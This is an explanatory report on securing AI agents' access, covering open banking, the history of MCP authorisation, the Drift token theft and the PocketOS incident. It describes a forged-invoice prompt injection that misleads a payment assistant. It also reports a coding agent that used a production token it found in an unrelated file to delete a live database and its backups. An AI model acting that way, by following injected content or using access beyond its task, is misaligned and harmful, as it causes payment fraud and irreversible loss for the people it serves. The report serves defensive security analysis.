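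PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reports that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is moving to lift the ban on banks charging for data access. Experts interviewed in Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) expect either banks or financial technology companies to sue, depending on the fees.

Meanwhile, banks are making their own rules for agents. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive said in October that the bank will not let outside AI agents move money or pay bills from customers' accounts, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026). Other major banks are trying to keep agents out, and Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect the matter to go to court.

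A bank in the EU would have less freedom to do this. The Council's text allows banks to restrict an approved company case by case, on objective evidence of suspected fraud, but forbids them from shutting such companies out on general grounds of fraud prevention. An agent that logs in with the customer's password would not have this protection. The EU's rules therefore encourage agents to work through an approved company, which the bank can at least identify and hold responsible.

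### What carries over to AI agents

A register of approved parties would work for agents much as it does for payment companies, but it would need more detail. PSD2's certificates identify a company. If that company runs ten agents and one misbehaves, a bank that knows only the company's name has to block all ten or none. The UK directory comes closer to that level of detail because it also registers a company's individual software products.

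Narrow permissions also suit AI agents. The strictest version, in which the customer approves one payment of a fixed amount to a fixed payee, is safe but lets an agent do little on its own. Variable recurring payments, which UK banks already offer for some purposes, are a better model. The customer sets a maximum for each payment and for each month, and the company can make payments within those limits without asking again. If someone allows an assistant to pay one supermarket up to £50 at a time and £200 a month, the assistant can misspend at most £200 a month with that permission.

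AI agents' access can easily be made to expire, as open banking access does, but the interval has to fit the task. 180 days suits a budgeting app that does the same thing every morning. It would be far too long for an agent used to book one holiday, whose access should end when the booking is made. Someone other than the agent's operator should also enforce the expiry date. The UK's 90-day confirmation is weak because it relies on the company using the access to enforce it.

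Approving a company, however, doesn't establish that an agent acting for it will choose suitable actions. Regulators examine things like a payment company's management, security and insurance. They can reasonably assume that its software will send the payment the customer asked for, because developers wrote it to do that. But an agent may choose the wrong payment.

Suppose an approved company offers an assistant that pays household bills of up to £500. A customer is expecting an invoice from her plumber, and a criminal emails a forged one for £480 with different bank details. The assistant reads it and pays. The company's certificate is valid, the customer consented to bill payments, and the amount is within the limit. The bank's check of the payee's name may not help either, because the assistant takes the name from the forged invoice, and the criminal can make that name match the account.

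It isn't obvious who would bear the loss. The EU's new refund covers a consumer manipulated by a criminal posing as the bank, but here the criminal posed as a plumber and manipulated a program. The bank could say the fault lay in the part of the transaction the payment company controlled. The payment company might in turn blame the model's developer, which needs no approval under these rules if it never connects to the bank.

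To prevent the payment, someone would have to test the assistant with forged invoices before launch, and again whenever the model changes. The tests that PSD2 requires check only that a company's software and a bank's interface can exchange messages correctly. A simpler protection would be to let the assistant pay only people the customer has paid before, and make her approve any new bank details. The forged invoice would then prompt a request to add a new account for a plumber whose details she already had, and she would have some chance of noticing.

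## How the Model Context Protocol added authorisation after release

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, in November 2024 without any rules on who could connect. Developers built thousands of servers with it. The protocol's maintainers added authorisation in four revisions between March 2025 and July 2026. European regulators, by contrast, set the conditions for access to bank accounts before most banks opened their interfaces.

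### What MCP connects, and why it spread

Without a common standard, developers have to write a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application with a service, so ten applications and 50 services would need 500 connectors. If they all support MCP, each application and each service needs only one piece of connecting software, or 60 in all. In *Exposed by Design*, a survey of public MCP servers, Padilla (2026) attributes the protocol's rapid spread to how easily a developer can use it to expose an existing database, command line or cloud service.

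By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times as often as at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, so the figure is better evidence of growth than of the number of users.

An AI application, such as a chat assistant or a coding program, contains an MCP client, which connects to MCP servers. Each server is a program that offers tools and carries out calls to them, often by calling an API. On request from the client, the server returns a list of its tools, which the application passes to the model. The model chooses a tool largely by reading its description. The server's author can write anything in that description, so it is a good place to hide a prompt injection.

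A local server runs on the user's computer and works with the user's files and permissions. The AI application starts it and exchanges text with it directly, through a channel called stdio, so nobody can reach it over the internet. A remote server has a web address and can receive requests from anyone, so it needs the same protection as any public API.

### November 2024 to July 2026

The original Model Context Protocol (2024) specification stated that authentication and authorisation were not yet part of the standard and invited developers to help design them. In the meantime, clients and servers could agree on their own method. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now oversees MCP, explains that the protocol's designers had in mind a single desktop application talking to a local server. Leaving out authorisation made some sense there, since the person who starts the server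 is also the person using it. But the first release also included a way to connect over the web, so for four months developers who followed the standard to put an MCP server on the internet had to devise their own way to protect it.

Local servers also needed credentials for the services they connected to. Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, recalls that almost all the first sample servers relied on broad credentials that never expired. The samples for the code-hosting sites GitHub and GitLab accepted personal access tokens, which a user creates by hand and pastes into a program, and a database sample took a username and password. The maintainers later corrected the samples, but by then thousands of developers had followed the pattern.

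In March 2025 the maintainers added an authorisation framework based on OAuth 2.1, a draft update of OAuth, as the Model Context Protocol (2025) change list records. This gave remote servers a common way to turn away an unknown client, send the user to a login page and then accept a token. Implementing it could take a lot of work, because in the main example in the Model Context Protocol (2025) authorisation text, the MCP server also acted as the authorisation server, which logs users in and issues tokens. A developer who followed the example just to share a calendar had to build a login, a consent page and a system for issuing and expiring tokens. If users logged in through another company, the server had to store that company's token, issue a second one, and check that the first was still valid before accepting the second.

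The June 2025 revision moved the jobs of issuing tokens and handling logins from MCP servers to a separate authorisation server, according to Parecki (2025), an OAuth specialist who took part in the discussions. A company could use the authorisation server it already had.

The same revision dealt with a way of stealing tokens. A user might connect an assistant to a legitimate server and a malicious one that both rely on the same authorisation server. If a token worked at either, the malicious server could reuse the token it received to access the legitimate one. The maintainers required clients to name the server each token was for, and the Model Context Protocol (2025) change list gives this attack as the reason. Server owners still had to publish the location of their authorisation server and check that every incoming token was meant for their server.

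The next weakness was in how servers identified clients, the applications that connect to them. A server can't know every client in advance, so the March text recommended dynamic client registration, in which an unknown client registers itself automatically. An attacker could register a client under a familiar name, with a return address the attacker controlled. *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, 2025) proposed that a client instead identify itself by a web address where its developer publishes its name and return addresses. The maintainers made this the recommended method in November 2025.

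The November revision also let clients start with few permissions and request more when a task needed them, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025). This helps only if the server's owner has divided its tools into sensible scopes. If one scope covers reading, editing and deleting, a client that only needs to read must still request all three. The revision also required clients to get the user's explicit consent before installing or running a local server, according to Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026).

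The July 2026 revision addressed the mix-up attack, which affects clients that use several authorisation servers. An attacker who runs one of these servers tricks the client into sending it a login code issued by an honest server. Clients must now record which authorisation server they are using and, if the response identifies its sender, check it against that record. They must also keep the credentials from each authorisation server separate. The maintainers deprecated dynamic registration, but under the new policy in the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), deprecated features stay in the standard for at least twelve months, so dynamic registration will remain until at least July 2027.

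These fixes arrived in a revision that the maintainers called the largest since launch (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The revision also removed the opening handshake and the sessions that earlier servers used to track each connection. Server owners who put off rewriting their servers for those changes may also delay the authorisation fixes. Some delay is normal anyway. In January 2026, two months after the November revision, Stack Overflow (2026) described the June version as the more widely implemented of the two.

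### One connection under the current rules

The bookkeeper at an online shop wants a desktop AI assistant to read the shop's invoices. The shop's accounting service runs a remote MCP server that follows the July 2026 rules.

The assistant's client first sends a request without a token. The server refuses it, and its response can include the address of a public document and the scope the client needs, in this case permission to read invoices. The document names the authorisation server. The client downloads that server's description and checks that the identity in the description matches the address it used, as the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires. If an attacker's site presents the legitimate authorisation server's description, the client must reject that description.

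The client then identifies itself with its developer's web address. The authorisation server fetches the document at that address, confirms that the document contains the same address, and reads the client's name and permitted return addresses. The bookkeeper will see that name on the consent page. The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) sets out this process, which provides good evidence of who published the document but weaker evidence of which program sent the request. A desktop assistant usually receives its response at a local address on the user's computer, where another program could claim the assistant's identity and listen at that address. The authorisation server must therefore show the user where the response will go, and should add a warning when it can go only to the local computer.

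Before opening the browser, the client creates a random secret and sends the authorisation server only a scrambled version of it. It also requests a token for the accounting service's MCP server. The bookkeeper logs in, reads what the assistant is requesting and approves it. Her browser carries a one-time code back to the client, which checks the sender's identity if the response includes it. The client then exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token. Someone who intercepted the code could not make the exchange without the secret.

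The client attaches the token to every request. The MCP server checks that the token is genuine, that it hasn't expired, and that the authorisation server issued it for this MCP server. A token for the shop's calendar server fails the last check even if it came from the same authorisation server and belongs to the same bookkeeper.

If the bookkeeper later asks the assistant to correct an invoice, the server refuses the request and specifies the missing permission. The client can then send her back to the authorisation server for a new token. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the client should request the old permissions along with the new one, so that it doesn't lose any. This is convenient, but permissions accumulate. An assistant that needed to edit one invoice in March may still be able to edit invoices in December, unless the bookkeeper withdraws the permission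 or has to start the authorisation again.

Although the token is tied to one server, it is still a bearer token, so anyone who steals it can use it on that server. The maintainers recommend short-lived tokens but don't require them.

### Why a server must not pass the token on

The accounting service's MCP server probably gets the invoices from the accounting company's main API rather than storing them itself. The easiest way to fetch them is to forward the assistant's token, because the developer then doesn't have to set up a second login or write a good deal of extra code.

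This shortcut works only if the API accepts a token that the authorisation server issued for something else. If the API stops checking whom a token is for, it may also accept tokens that a malicious MCP server has collected from its users, which is the theft that the June 2025 revision was meant to prevent. The assistant, or anyone who stole its token, could also skip the MCP server and call the API directly. A limit of 50 invoices an hour on the MCP server would then have no effect. The API's logs would be less useful too, because a forwarded request and a direct one would carry the same token.

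The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids this practice, known as token passthrough. The MCP server must obtain its own token from the API's authorisation server. The assistant then uses one token to access the MCP server, and the MCP server uses another to access the API. Neither token works for the other connection.

As a result, the owner of the MCP server has more responsibility. The server may hold a token for every user's account at the service behind it, which makes it an attractive target. If it uses a single identity at that service for all its clients, it must also ask for the user's consent to each newly registered client. Otherwise, an attacker's client could exploit an approval the user gave earlier (a confused deputy attack).

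### Enterprise-managed authorisation

So far the bookkeeper has decided what the assistant can reach, but her employer may want to make that decision. In a company with 200 employees and 10 MCP servers, individual consent requires up to 2,000 approvals, and someone has to undo up to ten of them whenever an employee leaves. The Model Context Protocol blog's June 2026 announcement of enterprise-managed authorisation also mentions employees who connect a personal account to a work tool, which individual consent can't prevent.

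The extension hands the decision to the company's identity provider, the service through which staff log in to their work systems. The exchange goes as follows, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* documentation:

1. The employee logs in to the AI application through the identity provider, and the client keeps proof of the login.
2. The client asks the identity provider to exchange this proof for a signed statement that it can use with a particular MCP server.
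3. The identity provider checks the company's policy, such as the employee's group and role, and either issues the statement or refuses.
4. The client presents the statement to the MCP server's authorisation server, which verifies it and issues an access token.

The employee never sees a consent page. The MCP server still receives a token issued specifically for that server, so the protection against stolen and forwarded tokens remains. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, says that after checking the employer's statement, it still sets the scope of the tokens it issues.

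According to the documentation, a company can revoke an employee's access in one place with immediate effect. Revocation does stop new tokens from being issued immediately, but a token that the employee's assistant already has could keep working until it expires, unless the authorisation server cancels it. This is because, in the published sequence, the MCP server doesn't check with the identity provider on each request. A company that relies on central revocation should ask how long each service's tokens last.

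According to Okta's *Cross App Access extends MCP to bring enterprise-grade security*, the Cross App Access extension first appeared in MCP's November 2025 revision. The maintainers declared it stable in June 2026. Okta was the first identity provider to support it, and Anthropic's Claude applications and the code editor Visual Studio Code were the first clients. Seven services supported it at the announcement, including Asana, Figma and Atlassian, though Atlassian describes its version as a private beta. Companies have to switch the extension on.

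Approval by an administrator suits large companies better than individual consent does, but each decision affects more people. An employee who approves too much exposes her own account, while an administrator who does so exposes the accounts of everyone in the group, who may not know that their assistant has gained a new tool.

### What is mandatory and what is optional

| Practice | Status since July 2026 |
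|---|---|
| Having any authorisation | Optional |
| Using MCP's OAuth method for authorisation over the web | Recommended |
| Publishing the location of the authorisation server | Mandatory |
| Naming the intended server when requesting a token | Mandatory |
| Rejecting tokens issued for another server | Mandatory |
| Forwarding a client's token to another service | Forbidden |
| Requesting only the permissions a task needs | Recommended |
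| Issuing short-lived tokens | Recommended |
| Using the OAuth method for a local server | Discouraged |

The first two rows weaken most of the others. A server on the web with no authorisation complies with the standard, and the mandatory rules apply only to people who adopt the OAuth method. The March 2025 text made authorisation optional, and it has stayed optional since, although *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes OAuth as mandatory for authentication over the web since that date.

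A local server takes its credentials "from the environment". This usually means from environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. The AI application often copies these values from a configuration file. In April 2025 the security company Trail of Bits criticised MCP software that kept credentials in ordinary readable files. Its article *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* recommends the encrypted credential stores built into Windows and macOS, or OAuth where the service supports it.

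A key in a readable file is fairly safe from strangers on the internet but not from other software on the same computer, including an agent with a tool for reading files.

### Where the 8.5% figure comes from

Articles about MCP security often report that only 8.5% of MCP servers use OAuth. Skverer, a researcher at the security company Astrix, published this figure in October 2025. Astrix collected the README files (introductory documentation) of 5,205 GitHub repositories and used a language model to judge from these files whether each repository contained a real MCP server and which kinds of credentials its documentation mentioned.

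About 30% of the repositories did not contain real servers, leaving roughly 3,600 that did. The model found mentions of API keys or personal access tokens for about 53% of servers and OAuth for 8.5%. For another 26.4%, it detected credentials but did not identify their type. Excluding that last group raises the OAuth share to about 11.5%.

Most people also misread the study's figure. Skverer asked mainly how an MCP server proves its identity to the service behind it, for example when it logs in to GitHub, whereas MCP's authorisation rules mostly concern how a client proves its identity to the MCP server. Many of the servers were also open-source programs meant to run on users' own computers, where MCP's rules advise against the OAuth method. The study is good evidence that developers copied the early samples and their long-lived keys, but it can't establish how many live servers on the web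 lack OAuth.

Details of the sample were lost as others repeated the figure. *Only 8.5% of MCP Servers Use OAuth* (Dumbris, 2026) describes it as servers from public registries, community repositories and "enterprise deployments", although Astrix had read only public documentation on GitHub. Astrix and Dumbris also each recommend a remedy. Astrix sells a product for managing agents' credentials, and Dumbris argues for placing a gateway in front of the servers.

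### Measurements of live servers in 2026

Zhou and colleagues, mostly at Fudan University, used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, to find 28,715 candidate MCP servers, and sent each an MCP greeting. In May 2026, they reported that 7,973 had responded as live remote MCP servers. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools with no authentication, 29% used a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the servers by hand and found that one wasn't an MCP server.

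The 40.55% figure probably overstates the danger. Most of the open servers in the researchers' random sample were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One, however, was a company's internal customer database, which its owner had mistakenly put online without authentication. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

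They also tested 119 of the OAuth servers in depth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Flaws involving dynamic registration were the most common and affected 96.6% of the servers. For example, an attacker could register their own return address and receive the login code when a victim approved the request. The 119 were not a random sample of the 2,428 servers that used OAuth, because the researchers chose only servers that offered dynamic registration and had to drop 316 whose strict company access controls kept them out. The dropped servers may well have been better protected.

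Padilla's survey found OAuth to be much rarer. In four scans between 15 and 24 July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 MCP servers and tested 414 of them, of which 91.8% lacked OAuth. The remaining 8.2% is close to Skverer's 8.5% only by coincidence. Padilla confirmed a server only if it responded normally to a greeting without credentials, and excluded those that returned an authentication error, which is what a server following MCP's OAuth method is supposed to do. The survey therefore left out many servers that use OAuth, and Zhou and colleagues' 30% is the better estimate of how common it is.

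Padilla's other, more useful results include 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report and 687 tools that could run commands on the server's computer without access controls. Of the 464 servers Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 were gone three days later. Owners who put up a server for a few days are unlikely to review its security first, and an inventory of such servers would be out of date within a week.

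### Whether Anthropic should have waited

The best argument for releasing MCP early is that the first attempt at authorisation was poor. The March 2025 design lasted only 12 weeks before the maintainers moved logins and tokens out of the MCP server. If Anthropic had delayed the release until it had an authorisation framework, it might have launched with a similar design, and the OAuth specialists who improved it would have had less reason to take part. Enterprise-managed authorisation was likewise a response to complaints from companies that had tried the ordinary method. Open banking interfaces opened late and with many obstacles despite years of preparation.

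Developers gained a convenient standard from the early release, but some of the risk fell on other people. The customers in the exposed database had no say in whether its owner used MCP, and probably never knew. Each later revision also had to allow for existing servers, so dynamic registration will remain for at least another year after its flaws became clear.

It was hard to design ways to tie tokens to servers, identify unknown clients and handle several authorisation servers, and MCP's maintainers learned a lot from real use. But they could easily have written a rule in November 2024 that remote servers must refuse requests without a credential. The rule didn't depend on OAuth, since a fixed key would have been enough. MCP's software development kits could have enforced it by default, so that developers would have had to switch it off deliberately for a public demonstration.

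None of the four revisions would necessarily have protected the customer database, because its owner could have followed all four and still left authorisation out. Refusing access by default probably would have protected it, because the owner wanted an internal service and would have had to set a key before anyone could use it.

A default can't protect every server, because developers can remove it, and some would write their own software or choose an obvious key. Padilla found servers with predictable or empty tokens. In open banking, by contrast, a company needs a regulator's approval and a certificate before a bank will accept its requests. Nobody approves MCP servers, so much of their security depends on the software's default settings.

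### What a valid token can't decide

The shop's bookkeeper has now given her assistant permission to edit and delete invoices, and she asks it to clear out the duplicates. The assistant finds 40 monthly invoices to the same customer for a storage unit, mistakes them for duplicates because the amounts are the same, and deletes 39 of them.

The accounting server allowed the deletion because the token was genuine and current, the authorisation server had issued it for this server, and it covered deletion. A narrower scope would have prevented the loss, but it would also have blocked the task she had asked for.

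Since March 2025, MCP has let a server's author label a tool as read-only or destructive, and the AI application can use the label to decide when to ask the user before running the tool. But the application has to rely on the author to label the tool correctly, and the label describes the tool in general, so deleting one real duplicate and deleting three years of bills both count as destructive.

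Telling the two apart requires the invoice dates, which the authorisation server never receives. The accounting service could add a policy check that holds any deletion of more than five invoices until the bookkeeper has seen the list.

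## The theft of Drift's access tokens in August 2025

A valid token also works for someone who has stolen it. In August 2025, thieves used tokens they had stolen from Salesloft to copy customer records from hundreds of companies. Salesloft makes software for sales teams and owns Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites.

### Why Drift had standing access

A visitor to a company's website could ask Drift's chatbot a question, leave an email address and book a call. The company's sales staff needed those details in Salesforce, an online service where companies keep records of customers, sales and support requests. Drift's *Integration Settings, Mappings, and Errors, Oh My*, a guide for customers, explains that the chatbot sent potential customers' details, chats and booked meetings to Salesforce. On some plans, it could also receive lists of customer accounts from Salesforce.

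Drift ran around the clock, so it couldn't depend on an employee being there to log in. Instead, an employee approved the connection once through OAuth. Drift then used an access token and a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that a program can exchange for new access tokens without another approval. Customers could also connect Drift to other services, such as Google Workspace email and Slack. Salesloft had to store all these credentials where its software could use them, so a single break-in could expose even customers who had been careful with their own passwords.

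### From Salesloft's code to its customers' records

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which summarises an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, the thieves had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user and used GitHub access tokens to look for secrets. They then entered Drift's systems on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the thieves got into GitHub, and the summary of Mandiant's finished investigation doesn't explain it either.

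*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the theft, dates the misuse of the Salesforce tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thieves copied records of accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. They then searched the copies for more credentials, including passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for the data-storage service Snowflake. On 9 August they also used tokens from Drift Email to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

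Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. The last known misuse was two days earlier, so the revocation may have prevented further thefts but did not interrupt any known one. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that the notice gave no hint that anyone had already stolen tokens. Mandiant later found that the intrusion lasted until 5 September, so customers who reconnected promptly may have given Drift a new token before its systems were safe. Salesloft said it saw no sign of continuing malicious activity.

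Salesloft also said at first that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google advised every customer to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, omits "potentially" and says the breach impacted more than 700. The word matters because at least one company lost nothing when the thieves tried its token. CyberScoop's figure of hundreds of organisations with stolen data is safer.

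People carried out the theft. The FBI attributes it to "threat actors" who exploited Drift's tokens, and neither Google nor Salesloft describes a prompt injection or a harmful decision by Drift's model. The thieves bypassed the chatbot and could have stolen tokens in the same way from a supplier whose product contained no AI. But an AI product often becomes more useful as customers connect it to more of their systems, and each connection adds a credential that the supplier must protect.

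### Five days at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure and security company, used Drift to let website visitors contact it. According to its minute-by-minute account of the theft (Cloudflare, 2025), the thieves first logged in to its Salesforce system at 22:14 on 12 August. Over the next two days they listed the types of record the system held, counted the accounts, contacts and users, and checked how many requests the API would allow.

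On 17 August they returned from a different internet address and exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. They then deleted the export job to hide what they had done, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from other logs. Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare about the problem on 23 August.

Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put credentials in support requests, but some had done so. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all, and saw no suspicious activity connected with them. The theft of Drift's tokens had thus exposed credentials belonging to its customers' customers, who may never have heard of Drift.

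Other security companies lost similar data. Curry (2025) reports in *Salesloft Drift Supply Chain Incident* that Zscaler lost business contact details, product licensing information and text from support cases. Palo Alto Networks lost mostly business contacts, internal sales records and basic case data, according to its *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025).

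### Why the stolen token failed at Okta

Okta, the identity provider, also used Drift. *The Salesloft incident* (Okta, 2025) describes how the thieves tried a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce system and failed because the request came from an internet address that Okta had not approved.

This control required cooperation from Drift and Salesforce. According to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), Drift had published its range of IP addresses before the attack, and Salesforce let customers restrict an application's API access by address. Okta had required controls like this for its most important online services since late 2023. Other Drift customers could presumably have used the same Salesforce setting, and Cloudflare now recommends address restrictions to everyone.

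Okta is the only source for what happened on its systems, and both posts promote its products. But it credits a Salesforce setting rather than one of its own products, and says the failed attempts matched the details in Google's report. The restriction was tested again that autumn, when attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, a supplier of customer-management software. Okta, also a Gainsight customer, reports that it again lost nothing.

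Restricting access by IP address has limits. Sprout Social, which makes social media software, can't guarantee fixed addresses and tells customers who restrict Salesforce by address to lift the restriction for its account. The list of approved addresses also has to be narrow. The thieves first entered Cloudflare's Salesforce system from an AWS address, and Drift ran on AWS, so a customer that had approved all of AWS would have let them in. Thieves inside a supplier's systems could also send requests from an approved address, although the addresses that Google and Salesloft published don't suggest that these thieves did.

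Okta also recommends the Demonstrating Proof of Possession standard, which ties each token to a private key. But the thieves had been inside Drift's cloud systems and might have copied the keys too, unless Salesloft had stored them separately.

The protection also has to cover every connected service. Elastic, a search software company, found that its Salesforce system was unaffected but that Drift Email had exposed one employee's email account. Okta says many online services still don't offer address restrictions.

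### What a customer could settle before connecting Drift

A customer could name an owner for the connection without help, but the other important decisions also depended on Salesloft, Salesforce or another connected service.

| Decision | What it depended on |
|---|---|
| Data the connection could reach | Account permissions in Salesforce, and whether Drift worked with fewer of them |
| Token lifetime | Salesforce's settings, and Drift's ability to renew or reconnect |
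| Permitted network addresses | Fixed addresses from Drift and a restriction in Salesforce |
| Logs | Salesforce's records of logins and queries |
| Named owner | The customer alone |
| Revoking access | A way to disconnect Drift at each connected service |

Limiting the data the tokens could reach would have helped even if every other control had failed. Vanta, a compliance software company, explains in the instructions for its own connector that an application requesting Salesforce's general API scope gets the same access as the user who approves it. If that user is an administrator, the token may give access to almost everything. Vanta recommends creating a separate account with only the permissions the connector needs.

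Drift's guide doesn't list support cases among the data it exchanged with Salesforce. A customer that didn't use Drift for support could probably have denied it access to those cases, which would have protected the case text stolen from Cloudflare and Zscaler. It would not have protected the contact details, because Drift needed those. Customers also had a reason to grant broad permissions, since the guide lists incorrect permissions as one of the most common problems in connecting the two systems.

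Salesforce lets customers choose how long an application's refresh token lasts, but suppliers may not encourage them to shorten it. Limio, for example, tells its customers to keep the default. After the theft, Cloudflare began replacing the credentials for its connected services every week. A weekly replacement would have had roughly a two-in-three chance of falling between the first login and the export, which were about four and a half days apart. The actual protection is weaker than that, because the export took three minutes and the thieves could have done it on the first evening.

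For the same reason, an alarm triggered by a large export would probably have been too late. A better alarm would have flagged any successful Drift login from outside Drift's published IP addresses. Salesloft told customers to treat such logins as suspect after the theft, but customers could have set up that rule when they first connected the chatbot. At Cloudflare, it would have given staff four and a half days to respond before the export.

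Someone also has to read the alarms and the supplier's notices. Salesloft's notice appeared three days before anyone contacted Cloudflare directly. The attacker had already taken Cloudflare's data by then, but an owner who saw the notice and checked the logs could have started replacing the 104 exposed tokens sooner.

### Revoking access everywhere

On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce could cut off every customer's Salesforce connection at once because they controlled the OAuth tokens. Drift's other connections took longer to cut off. Google announced on 28 August that it had revoked the Drift Email tokens, 19 days after the thieves used them. Salesloft couldn't revoke API keys that customers had created at other services, so it told those customers to revoke the keys themselves, one service at a time.

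To do that, a customer needed a list of everything it had connected to Drift. Salesloft directed customers to the list in Drift's settings, but those settings became inaccessible when Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September. A customer that had kept its own inventory, with the steps for disconnecting each service, could have continued without Drift's settings.

A test of the plan should also cover how staff will work without the connection. On 28 August, Salesforce disabled all of Salesloft's integrations as a precaution, according to its *Security Advisories*. These included the integration with Salesloft's main sales product, where Mandiant found no evidence of compromise beyond limited reconnaissance. Customers could still make calls and send emails from that product, but their activity no longer reached Salesforce, and their sales forecasts were out of date or unavailable. The trade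 site Salesforce Ben reported that Salesforce restored those connections on 7 September but kept Drift's disabled.

### What Salesforce now requires of suppliers

In 2025 each customer had to find the address restriction and switch it on. Salesforce's *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* now shifts much of that work to suppliers. Any supplier with more than two customers using its application in production had to adopt four controls by 11 May 2026. Salesforce can suspend suppliers that don't comply or remove them from its marketplace.

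An allow-list of IP addresses for refresh tokens would have been the most useful control here. It would have stopped the thieves from renewing access from their own machines, but a stolen access token could still have worked until it expired, so customers still have reason to restrict all API access by IP address, as Okta did.

Suppliers must also use refresh tokens that work only once. With these tokens, any stolen copy would have stopped working when Drift renewed its access. If the thieves had renewed first, Drift's own copy would have failed, which could have alerted Salesloft to the theft.

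The other two requirements would have done little against this theft. Refresh tokens must expire after 30 days without use, which helps with forgotten connections but not with a chatbot in daily use. Suppliers must also protect the one-time login code with a random secret, as MCP clients do, but the thieves took tokens Drift already had.

Salesloft brought Drift back online on 16 September 2025. It has since announced that it will gradually retire the product and refer customers to 1mind, whose AI agents talk to potential buyers on websites and video calls (Demand Gen Report, *Clari + Salesloft, 1mind Partner to Advance Revenue Orchestration*, March 2026). Customers that switch will have to set limits on a new supplier's access. They should also revoke Drift's remaining tokens and keys, because taking the chatbot off a website doesn't necessarily cancel them.

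## The PocketOS database deletion of April 2026

A coding agent at PocketOS, a small American company, deleted its live database during a routine job, using a token it had found in the company's own files. The thieves who robbed Drift's customers, by contrast, had to break into a supplier to get its tokens.

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It rented its servers and storage from Railway, a hosting company. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account of the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day.

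### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026) dates the deletion to Friday, 24 April 2026. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but the 25th was a Saturday, and Crane wrote that day of "yesterday afternoon".

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool made by Anysphere, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the software where developers test changes before customers get them. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that Railway attaches to a program. Deleting the volume required a token, which the agent found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains with Railway's command-line tool.

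The agent sent Railway's API a single request containing the operation's name (`volumeDelete`) and the volume's ID. According to Crane, it took nine seconds.

The volume held the live production database that customers were using. Its attached backups were deleted with it, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people came to collect their rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of PocketOS's newest customers were missing from its database, although the payment service Stripe was still billing them.

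Railway restored the data about two days after the deletion. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team did so within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Crane had alerted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later the company still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

### A token within the agent's reach

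Critics asked why Crane had given an agent access to production. "Didn't give it access, it found it," he replied, according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. But anyone who leaves a production token where a coding agent can read it has in effect given the agent that token. Crane accepted this part of the blame in a later reply, quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again*: "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer."

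PocketOS could have run the agent in a container, an isolated space holding only the project's files and staging credentials. The agent would still have encountered the mismatch and might still have decided to delete something, but it would have had no production token to use.

Crane says PocketOS would never have stored the token had it known what the token could do. He describes every Railway token as "effectively root", meaning it permits everything. In Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab points out that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or project. This token covered the whole account, the broadest option. But Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. In January, when announcing a new OAuth login, Railway (2026) had already written that people who created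 tokens by hand had to "hope they didn't mess up the permissions".

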